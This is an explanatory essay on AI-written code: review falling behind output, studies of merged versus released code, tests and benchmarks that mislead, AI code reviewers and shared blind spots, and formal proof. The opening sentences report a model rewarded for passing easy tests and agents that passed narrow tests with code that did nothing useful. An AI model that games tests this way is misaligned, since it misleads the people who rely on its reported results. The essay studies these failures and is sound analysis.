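This shows that a model can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often current agents do. The model was tiny by today's standards. More importantly, the reward for programming came from a rule that imitated people's habits, not from their ratings, and rewarding a model for passing two easy tests strongly encourages this result. The rule did predict the students' judgements almost as well as they predicted one another's. A company that used thorough tests, and kept them where the model couldn't access them, would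 remove much of the incentive. The problem isn't confined to small models, though. In 2025, agents used by McCarthy's team at StrongDM passed narrow tests with code that did nothing useful.

### Cues that have lost their value

Willison can no longer judge a project by its documentation and tests, because he can have an agent produce both in half an hour. The effort they took used to suggest, though it never proved, that somebody had taken care over the rest of the program too. People who can't examine the code have even fewer other ways to judge it.

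| Cue | Why it used to help | Why it helps less now |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy, consistent code | Careless programmers seldom bothered | An agent writes faulty code just as neatly |
| Full documentation | Writing it made the author think through the program | A model can describe what code should do without checking that it does it |
| Many passing tests | Somebody had thought about what could go wrong | An agent may test only the cases it had already thought of |
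| Confident explanations | People often sound unsure when they are | Some developers complain that assistants always sound confident |
| Polished screens | Somebody had spent weeks on the product | An agent can make them in minutes |

Good documentation stops being evidence that an app is sound if agents write it equally often for sound and faulty apps. In a hypothetical example, half of all small apps are sound, and 80% of the sound ones but only 20% of the faulty ones have good documentation. A well-documented app then has an 80% chance of being sound. If agents instead write good documentation for 95% of both kinds, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for an app picked without looking at the documentation.

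A missing cue might still be a warning. An app with no tests probably deserves less trust than one with a hundred, and code that doesn't run is certainly wrong. Users also seem to have noticed that neat code can be faulty, but they have nothing to replace the old cues. In the survey, all three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code is sometimes clean and well-structured, and that it is often flawed.

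Evidence from outside the agent keeps its value better, such as the result of checking a date calculator against a calendar or having someone try to break into an app. The secretary could ask a friend who programs to log in as an ordinary member and spend an hour trying to fetch other people's records. If the friend succeeds, the secretary has found the fault, and if not, she knows that the methods her friend tried don't work, at least until the agent next changes the app.

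## Does human review keep up with the output?

The secretary has nobody to review her app unless a friend volunteers. Developers at software companies have colleagues who know how to review code, so they mostly lack time. When pull requests arrive faster than people can read them, a team can let them queue, find more reviewers, read each one less carefully, or merge some unread. One company did all four within about a year and let researchers study its records.

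### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use.

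In April 2026, ten months after the email, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, roughly double the 21.2 a month in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written, up from almost none. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, but the researchers can't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or ones that AI had just introduced. They also have no measure of how useful the added code was.

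### Separating AI from everything else

Output could have risen for reasons other than AI, such as a new product or a manager tracking output. To account for this, He et al. compared each developer's output with the same developer's output in earlier months, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't have ruled out other explanations, because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues before they started using AI.

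Suppose Dana opened 20 pull requests a month before she began using AI in March and 26 a month afterwards, while her colleagues went from 20 to 22. Her increase was six and theirs was two, so the estimated effect of AI is the other four. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It is "staggered" when people start at different times. If Eli started in August, the researchers would look for a change in his output around then, so a company-wide event in March couldn't explain both changes.

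The method assumes that without AI, Dana's output would have changed as her colleagues' did. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports this. But the assumption fails if Dana started using AI in the same month that she decided to work harder. In the comparison group, 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the tools had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written, which probably makes AI's effect look smaller than it was.

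The researchers estimate that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and that by April 2026 a developer with typical accumulated use was producing about 1.5 times as much as before. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

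This careful design doesn't cover the figures on review, which describe the whole company over time with no comparison group. They therefore can't prove that AI caused the changes. Managers might have brought in automated reviewers anyway.

### What happened to review

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The number of developers opening pull requests also grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Reviewers' workload rose because each developer was opening about twice as many pull requests.

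The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Falling shares of a growing total are hard to picture, so suppose the company started with 1,000 pull requests a month and ended with 3,100:

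| What a pull request got | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human review with a written comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 110 | 990 | 9 times |

Pull requests without a substantive review (the last two rows combined) grew about fourfold, from 610 to 2,450. These numbers are approximate because the growth in volume and the shares may start from different months. For instance, the share of merged pull requests with a substantive review had peaked at about 48% before the mandate. Measured from that peak, the number of substantively reviewed requests would have grown only 1.4 times.

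The number of pull requests that people commented on therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer could apparently do only so much close reading and approved the extra pull requests quickly.

Written comments are a crude measure of how carefully people review code, because "Looks good, thanks" counts as a comment and someone who reads 60 lines closely may find nothing to say. A reduced need for discussion doesn't seem to explain the increase in silent approvals. In the comparison within the company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

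AI-written requests were also no less likely than the others to get a human review, so reviewers don't seem to have skipped reviewing agents' work while checking handwritten code as before. By the end, though, there was little handwritten code left to compare.

Merging also slowed in 2025, until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure fell in 2026 because fewer pull requests were waiting for a human to comment. Late in the period, the company had begun sending some through AI review and automatic approval. For pull requests with a substantive review, however, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the rush to 114 at its peak, and was still around 73 in 2026.

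He and colleagues counted reviewers and reviews, but not the hours people spent on them. Still, these counts are better evidence of a widening gap in time than the backlog at the anonymous financial company, because they cover both the code and the people. The counts come from a single company that was keen on AI and paid for as much of it as anyone wanted. A less enthusiastic company might have kept more of its review and merged less code.

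Volunteer projects have fewer options because they can't hire reviewers. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their core developers' time. Even when a submission is rejected, someone has spent time reviewing it.

### What revert rates can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as human review declined. If unread changes were breaking the software, reverts should have become more common.

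The number of reverts did rise. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened about 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Customers notice how often things break, which can increase even when reverts make up a smaller share of pull requests. If a company goes from 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests to 45 in 3,100, the share falls from 2% to 1.5% while the number more than doubles.

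A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Agents may make reverts less common, because a team that can get a repair in ten minutes has less reason to undo the change. Nobody notices a fault like the one in the tennis club's app, where any member can fetch another member's record, so it doesn't lead to a revert. The data also end in April 2026, so people had little time to notice faults merged that spring.

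He and colleagues also looked at what pull request authors did after merging. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another kind. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were just busier. The check is fairly crude, because authors open a bug fix within a week nearly half the time, and the researchers couldn't see whether the fix changed the same files.

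Reverts are good at revealing faults that stop people working. If a change breaks the login page, customers complain within the hour and someone reverts it. If the company had begun merging many more such changes, the share of reverts would probably have risen. He et al. therefore claim evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage to the code.

### From code to released software

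Merging a pull request doesn't mean that anyone uses the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to follow the work through to users. They combined public records on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its AI tools. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

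The researchers studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and autonomous agents that work unsupervised and then submit a pull request. Each tool's effect mostly shrank as the work got closer to release. The largest exception was that autonomous agents increased pull requests more than the files and commits that go into them.

| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
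|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable | 30% |

The last column adds up the unrounded figures. Autonomous agents have no entry for releases because they can't publish one themselves.

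Accounts of this study quote different numbers. Quartz (2026) compares 741% more lines of code with 20% more releases, the figures for supervised agents alone. The paper's abstract reports 180% more commits and 30% more releases for all the tools together. Both sets of figures are correct, but lines of code exaggerate the gap because agents write longer code for the same job. For judging whether review keeps up, the most useful comparison is probably between the 148% increase in pull requests and the 30% increase in releases.

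The comparison uses averages of each developer's own percentage change, so a person who codes on occasional weekends counts as much as someone who codes all week. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The release figures also exclude everyone who hadn't released anything in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, which was most people, including anyone who published a first program with an agent's help.

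A release can also contain any amount of work. A team that publishes a new version every month could put three times as much work into each one without changing its number of releases. The 30% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much more software reached users.

Between 2023 and early 2025, developers added roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store. By April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't grow either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more time to find and try them.

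### Why eight times the input may add little

Demirer and colleagues think the gains fade because people still have to do part of the work at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output that reaches a stage and the human effort there. This measures how easily one can replace the other. If it were very high, plenty of code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. At zero, the two would be useful only in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes, and 0.25 is close to that.

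Economists often use a formula in which this elasticity stays constant. Assume for simplicity that AI input (A) and human effort (H) have equal weight, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is 1 − 1/0.25, or −3, and the formula becomes:

```
output = [ (A^-3 + H^-3) / 2 ]^(-1/3)
```

If the AI input rises to 8 while human effort stays at 1, the AI term is 8 to the power of −3, which is 1/512, or about 0.002. Averaging that with 1 gives 0.501, and raising 0.501 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26, so output rises by about 26%. Doubling the AI input alone would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only about 26%, because the AI term can't fall below zero. Doubling both inputs would double the output.

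The equal weights are only for illustration. In the researchers' best fit, the work arriving from the previous stage has a weight of 0.75 and the human effort 0.25, so an eightfold increase would add about 58% at a single stage. But code passes through five such stages on its way from lines to releases. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines and applying the formula at each stage gives these results:

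| Stage | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The fit is fairly close for a formula with two adjustable numbers, but the researchers call their model highly stylised. They fitted it only to autocomplete, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, while agents also help at later stages. The human effort at each stage could equally be design, testing or deciding what customers want, so 0.25 doesn't specifically measure the effect of review.

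The calculation also holds human effort fixed, but a company with too few reviewers can hire more, reassign staff, or stop requiring human review. In the model, AI output that needs human review has no value until someone has reviewed it. The company that He and colleagues studied merged much of its output without human review, and so avoided part of this limit. Whether that was wise depends largely on how well automated reviewers work. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if tools take over more of the later stages.

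### Where the saved time went

Chen and Stratton, doctoral students in economics at Harvard, have some evidence that when AI saves developers time on coding, they mostly get more coding to do rather than more time to review. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they analysed the descriptions of about 17 million tasks at 500 firms, taken from Jira, a program that teams use to assign and track work.

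The study sorted tasks by how much AI coding tools were likely to help with them. Changing a screen or tidying up existing code counted as exposed to AI, while administrative and security work did not. Before firms adopted GitHub Copilot or Cursor, exposed tasks made up 54% of a worker's monthly tasks. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point, whereas it should have fallen if engineers had moved on to planning and coordination.

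One point is a very small change. Reviewing a colleague's pull request often doesn't get its own Jira entry, so engineers could have spent many more hours on review without affecting this result much. The study also covers only interactive tools, and autonomous agents could produce a different pattern.

Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for tracking engineering teams, has summarised a preliminary paper by the same two researchers. The paper covers 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to the summary, coding got faster but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly, and code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". The summary gives no figure for quality and doesn't explain how the researchers measured it, and their own post about tasks doesn't discuss quality. Citing this work as evidence that quality held up would be premature.

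Jellyfish suggests that teams may have used some of the time they saved for more thorough reviews. He et al. found nearly the reverse at their company. Both could be right, since developers have time to spare when they finish each task a bit sooner, but not when agents open pull requests all day.

### Was review a good filter to begin with?

Some programmers aren't worried that review may fall behind, because they never believed it caught many bugs. A 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford is titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. The experiments on security give the idea some support, because if nearly every developer leaves the same fault in a website, a colleague with similar training may well approve it.

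Suppose the sceptics are right, one pull request in 20 has a serious fault, and a reviewer who writes a comment catches one fault in five. In the earlier example of 1,000 pull requests, 50 have faults, reviewers catch about four, and 46 get through. With 3,100 pull requests, 155 have faults, reviewers catch six or seven, and about 148 get through.

If reviewers had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, about 143 faults would still have got through. The drop in commenting therefore accounts for only five or six of the added faults, and the extra code accounts for nearly a hundred. If reviewers instead caught four faults in five, the drop in commenting would account for about 22. In either case, most of the added faults come from the extra code, assuming that each change is as likely to be faulty as before. These estimates leave out any faults the automated reviewers caught.

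This reply is fair about bugs. It would also explain why reverts stayed fairly stable, because removing a poor filter shouldn't change much. But a company that relies on this argument has to admit that its old review process wasn't protecting it either, and that it now merges three times as many changes.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. If nobody reviews a change, the programmer who wrote it still knows what it does, but if an agent wrote it and the person who asked for it didn't read it, nobody knows. In the earlier example, the number of changes that no second person looked at grew from 110 a month to 990, and by then agents were writing most of them. Revert rates can't measure this loss of knowledge, which is part of what Storey calls cognitive debt.

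### Sorting changes by risk

A more practical reply is that many changes don't need a human reader, so a team can save its reviewers for the ones that do. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to keep track of which code people no longer read. If the decision is left until review, a tired reviewer with 40 requests waiting is likely to judge too many of them safe.

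The researchers don't report what the company's unreviewed changes contained. But 32% of pull requests had no human review and only 22% had ten lines or fewer, so even if every change that small had skipped review, nearly a third of the unreviewed ones would have been longer. The extra work also wasn't mainly maintenance, such as updating outside software. For a developer with typical AI use in April 2026, maintenance had grown 1.9 times, compared with 2.1 times for features and 2.6 times for bug fixes.

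Size is a poor guide to risk anyway, as with a three-line change to who can log in. A better test might be whether a revert would be an adequate remedy. It is if people would notice the fault quickly and undoing the change would also undo the harm. A professional team that ran a booking system like the tennis club's could sort its changes like this:

| Change | Would a fault be noticed quickly? | Would undoing the change undo the harm? | Who should read it |
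|---|---|---|---|
| A new colour for the booking button | Yes | Yes | Nobody needs to |
| A new layout for the fixtures page | Yes | Yes | Nobody, or whoever is free |
| Bookings of two hours instead of one | Only when two bookings overlap | Mostly, after some apologies | Someone who knows the booking rules |
| A change to who can fetch a member's record | Perhaps never | No, because the data is already out | Someone who knows about access control |

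Sorting out the pull requests that don't need review could greatly reduce the reviewers' work. If half of the 3,100 pull requests were safe to skip, the 650 substantive reviews that the company's people already do would cover 42% of the rest, slightly more than the 39% of all pull requests they covered before the increase. Without sorting, covering 39% would take about 1,210 reviews, nearly twice as many.

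Someone still has to sort the changes. A team can automate part of this with simple rules, such as sending any change to the login files to a particular person. But an agent told to change the colour of a button might also edit the code behind it, and a rule based on the pull request's title would miss this. Rules based on which files have changed are safer, but someone still has to know which files matter.

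The team could also read a random sample of the changes it has decided to skip. Suppose 1,550 changes a month go unread, and a reviewer picks 50 of them and finds no serious fault. The true rate of serious faults is then probably below about 6%, which could still mean some 90 faulty changes a month. A sample of 300 with no serious faults would lower that limit to about 1%, or roughly 15 changes a month, but it would require nearly half as many close readings as the 650 substantive reviews that the company's people now manage.

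## Can tests and AI reviewers replace human judgement?

If people can't read all the code, machines might check it for them. McCarthy's team at StrongDM relies entirely on automated checks, and the company that He and colleagues studied now uses automated review on most of its pull requests. Human reviewers miss many problems too, so automated checks could replace them without being perfect, provided they catch what a competent reader would have caught, even when AI both writes and checks the code.

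### What a passing test establishes

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for one chosen input. The program could still fail on other inputs, and the expected result could itself be wrong. A test also doesn't detect problems outside what it checks, so a test that checks whether the app saves a booking will pass even if the app also emails the member's phone number to the whole club.

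When a person writes the tests and an agent writes the code, a misreading by either one will usually make a test fail. An agent that writes both can put the same misreading in both. By "juniors may not book after eight", the secretary means that juniors can't have a court after eight in the evening. An agent might think she means that juniors can't use the booking page after eight:

```
# in the app
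refuse_if(member.is_junior and time_now >= 20:00)

# in the tests
set_clock(20:30)
expect_refusal(junior books court 1 for Saturday at 10:00)
```

The test passes, but a junior who opens the app at breakfast can book a court for nine that night, and one who opens it at half past eight can't book for Saturday morning. More tests based on the same reading of the rule would pass too. If another agent wrote tests from the secretary's message without seeing the code, it might read the rule differently. A failing test would then reveal the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to ask the secretary what she meant.

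*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds that language models' programming mistakes are more alike than people's. Tests written by models missed far more faults in human code than in model-written code. This is partly reassuring for someone whose code is all AI-written, but it doesn't help when the test's expected result is also wrong.

### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would refuse

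In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review of the same code. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests those developers had written, and its code passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

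METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

| Problem | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

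METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task originally took. It warns that both projects have unusually high standards, that the sample is small, and that a better-equipped agent might have done better. Most of these problems wouldn't bother the secretary, at least not at first. The kind in the first row would, but only one pull request out of four had it.

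In a larger study, METR (2026) had projects' own maintainers, the people who decide what gets merged, review AI-written patches, or sets of changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source Python projects, each with tests taken from the original fix. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

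The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches that pass the tests.

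The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR says its results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

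Maintainers rejected some patches for bad style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Simon Ritter, a technical executive at the Java company Azul, argues in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that such judgements are partly the maintainer's opinion. The 68% figure supports his view. If nobody will read the code, rejections for style matter only if untidy code is harder to change later. But maintainers also rejected patches that didn't fix the reported problem or that broke something else. Those rejections are evidence against relying on tests, because the patches had passed them.

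### Tests that are wrong themselves

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

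In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. METR checked 27 issues for wrongly rejected patches and found them on only one. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked only at problems that its model often failed, where faulty tests would be most common.

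OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passed 80.3% of them must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

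This evidence probably exaggerates the problem for a team testing its own product. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, but the benchmarks used them to judge every other fix. The second audit also contains good evidence for automated checking. AI agents examined the suspicious tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately judged each task, and "not broken" was never their most common answer for a task the agents had flagged. But the engineers found more broken tasks than the agents (249 to 200) and noticed inadequate tests more than twice as often.

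### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer checks a proposed change for ways it could fail and comments on particular lines, as a colleague would. Some also open other files, run the code and write small tests. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, was an early model for finding faults in code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) says that CriticGPT influenced OpenAI's current reviewer but wasn't suitable for everyday use. The paper also reports that a reviewer that could read and run the whole codebase caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

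A reviewer that reports every suspicion wastes people's time, and they soon stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues weigh up a comment roughly like this:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the comment
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose catching a fault now saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. One with a 20% chance loses an average of one minute (12 − 5 − 8 = −1), so the AI reviewer should not post it. OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms.

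The answer changes when a fault would do a lot of harm. If leaking the members' phone numbers would cause the club 100 hours of trouble, even a 1% suspicion would be worth raising. The formula also assumes that somebody can check the comment. The secretary can't, so she would have to ask the agent to deal with it and trust the result.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests from open-source Python projects, each known to have introduced a particular defect. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own comments before submitting them, found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found only 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged it by how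 sensible its comments looked would greatly overestimate its ability to find defects.

People had merged all these pull requests, so any human review they got had missed all 174 defects. Catching a third of them shows that AI review can add something to human review. The comparison leaves out the defects that people caught, so it can't show which kind of reviewer is better. The task was also easier than real review, because the researchers had removed defects that an AI model had classified as impossible to spot from the code. They conclude that these tools should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged.

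Newer models did better on a different task. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 AI-written patches for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong based on stricter tests and their own later check. The reviewers could run code but couldn't search the internet.

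Claude Opus 5.5, on its high-effort setting, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected just two of the 35 correct ones. No model on any setting accepted fewer wrong patches than that. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 16.7% of Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong. At that rate, 1,000 patches would turn out like this:

| | Opus accepts | Opus rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 833 correct patches | 785 | 48 |
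| 167 wrong patches | 76 | 91 |

Reviews by Opus would raise the share of correct patches among those merged from 83.3% to 91.2%, at about 12 cents a review. That is good value for an extra check, but a team that used Opus in place of human reviewers would still merge 76 wrong patches.

The count of wrong patches may be too high. An AI model judged that the original problem report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55, and did not require it for 32, so some of the acceptances counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of AI review, though their results do not favour it.

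Opus rarely rejected correct patches, but Haiku, the smallest model, rejected 20% of them on its medium setting. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code failed its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. The models compared the code with a written description and had no tests. The secretary would be in a similar situation if she pasted code into a chatbot and asked whether it does what she wanted.

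### What developers do with the comments

Most figures from everyday use count how often developers act on a comment. They differ so much that it matters how the researchers counted:

| Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments by OpenAI's reviewer that led the author to change the code | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments by several AI reviewers that a person marked as resolved or said they had dealt with | 71% |
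| Lin and colleagues | Comments by CodeRabbit that a developer replied to and accepted | 36.4% |

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 342 popular Python projects. Its count of resolved comments probably overstates how useful the AI reviews were, because people can mark a comment as resolved just to clear it from the page. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 projects. It covered only the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, out of nearly 333,000. Developers rejected 56.3% of these, but people may be more likely to reply when they disagree. When CodeRabbit reported that something didn't work properly, developers dismissed the comment as invalid 35.8% of the time.

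The companies that sell AI reviewers report better results. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its own reviewer. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Engineers might ignore bad comments without marking them, so the true share could be higher. Anthropic still leaves approval to people. Trębacz and colleagues say fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need later bug fixes. That would be the best evidence, but they give no numbers.

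None of these figures includes the faults that a reviewer failed to mention. Developers could accept every comment and still merge a serious fault. They also knew enough to reject bad advice. The secretary, who lacks that knowledge, would have to accept every comment from a reviewer like CodeRabbit, including many that developers would reject.

### When author and reviewer miss the same faults

Two imperfect checks can work well together if they miss different faults. Suppose an agent checks its own code and misses 20 of every 100 faults, and a separate AI reviewer also misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 20% of the 20 faults that remain, so four get through. If they miss the same faults, all 20 get through. In general, when each check misses a share p of the faults and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p × (1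 − p).

| Correlation between the misses | Faults that both miss, out of 100 | Share of the remaining 20 that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 20 | 0% |

A reviewer that catches 80% of faults in a trial can therefore be useless on the faults that reach it in practice. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when the author and reviewer come from the same family of models, because they share much of their training. It adds that a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. That is slightly overstated, because a model can also check the code against how software usually works. It might well detect that any member can fetch any other member's record, since that is a common fault. But it couldn't tell from the code which meaning of "after eight" the secretary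 intended.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In about four in five, the author and reviewer came from the same product. The share was 95.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.5% for Claude Code. Two agents from the same product may still run on different models.

It is less clear how strongly the errors correlate in code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more similar, so the problem may persist as models improve. However, most of the questions were multiple choice and unrelated to code review.

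Song's own experiment used 30 pieces of AI-written work with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Only a third of the pieces were code, and Song admits that some of the records can't be verified.

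Asking the same model again may not help much. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time, it gave the same verdict on every one. Starting a new conversation might help more. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. However, it tested older models, mostly on mathematics, and Song found no clear benefit from having a model review its work in a new conversation.

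OpenAI's code reviewer and coding agent use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether the reviewer is too lenient with the agent's code. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% on human-written ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the reviewer works about equally well on both. But these rates aren't conclusive, because a fault that both the agent and the reviewer miss never leads to a comment.

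### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification avoids some of these problems by using mathematical proof. Someone writes a specification in a precise logical language, and a person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A separate program, called a proof checker, rejects the proof if any step is invalid. This is the best case for the view that nobody needs to read the code, because a sound checker catches mistakes in the program or the proof regardless of who wrote each one and whether they share blind spots.

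For the tennis club, part of the specification might be:

```
for any two different bookings a and b of the same court:
    a ends before or when b starts, or b ends before or when a starts
```

No set of tests could try every pair of bookings, but a proof covers them all, including the overlapping two-hour bookings that a sensible set of tests might miss. But an app that refuses every booking also meets this specification. Someone has to notice that and add a rule that members can book any free court they are allowed to use. The proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it, such as the database and the server. A proof that the app never shows a phone number to the wrong person wouldn't cover a backup file that anyone can download.

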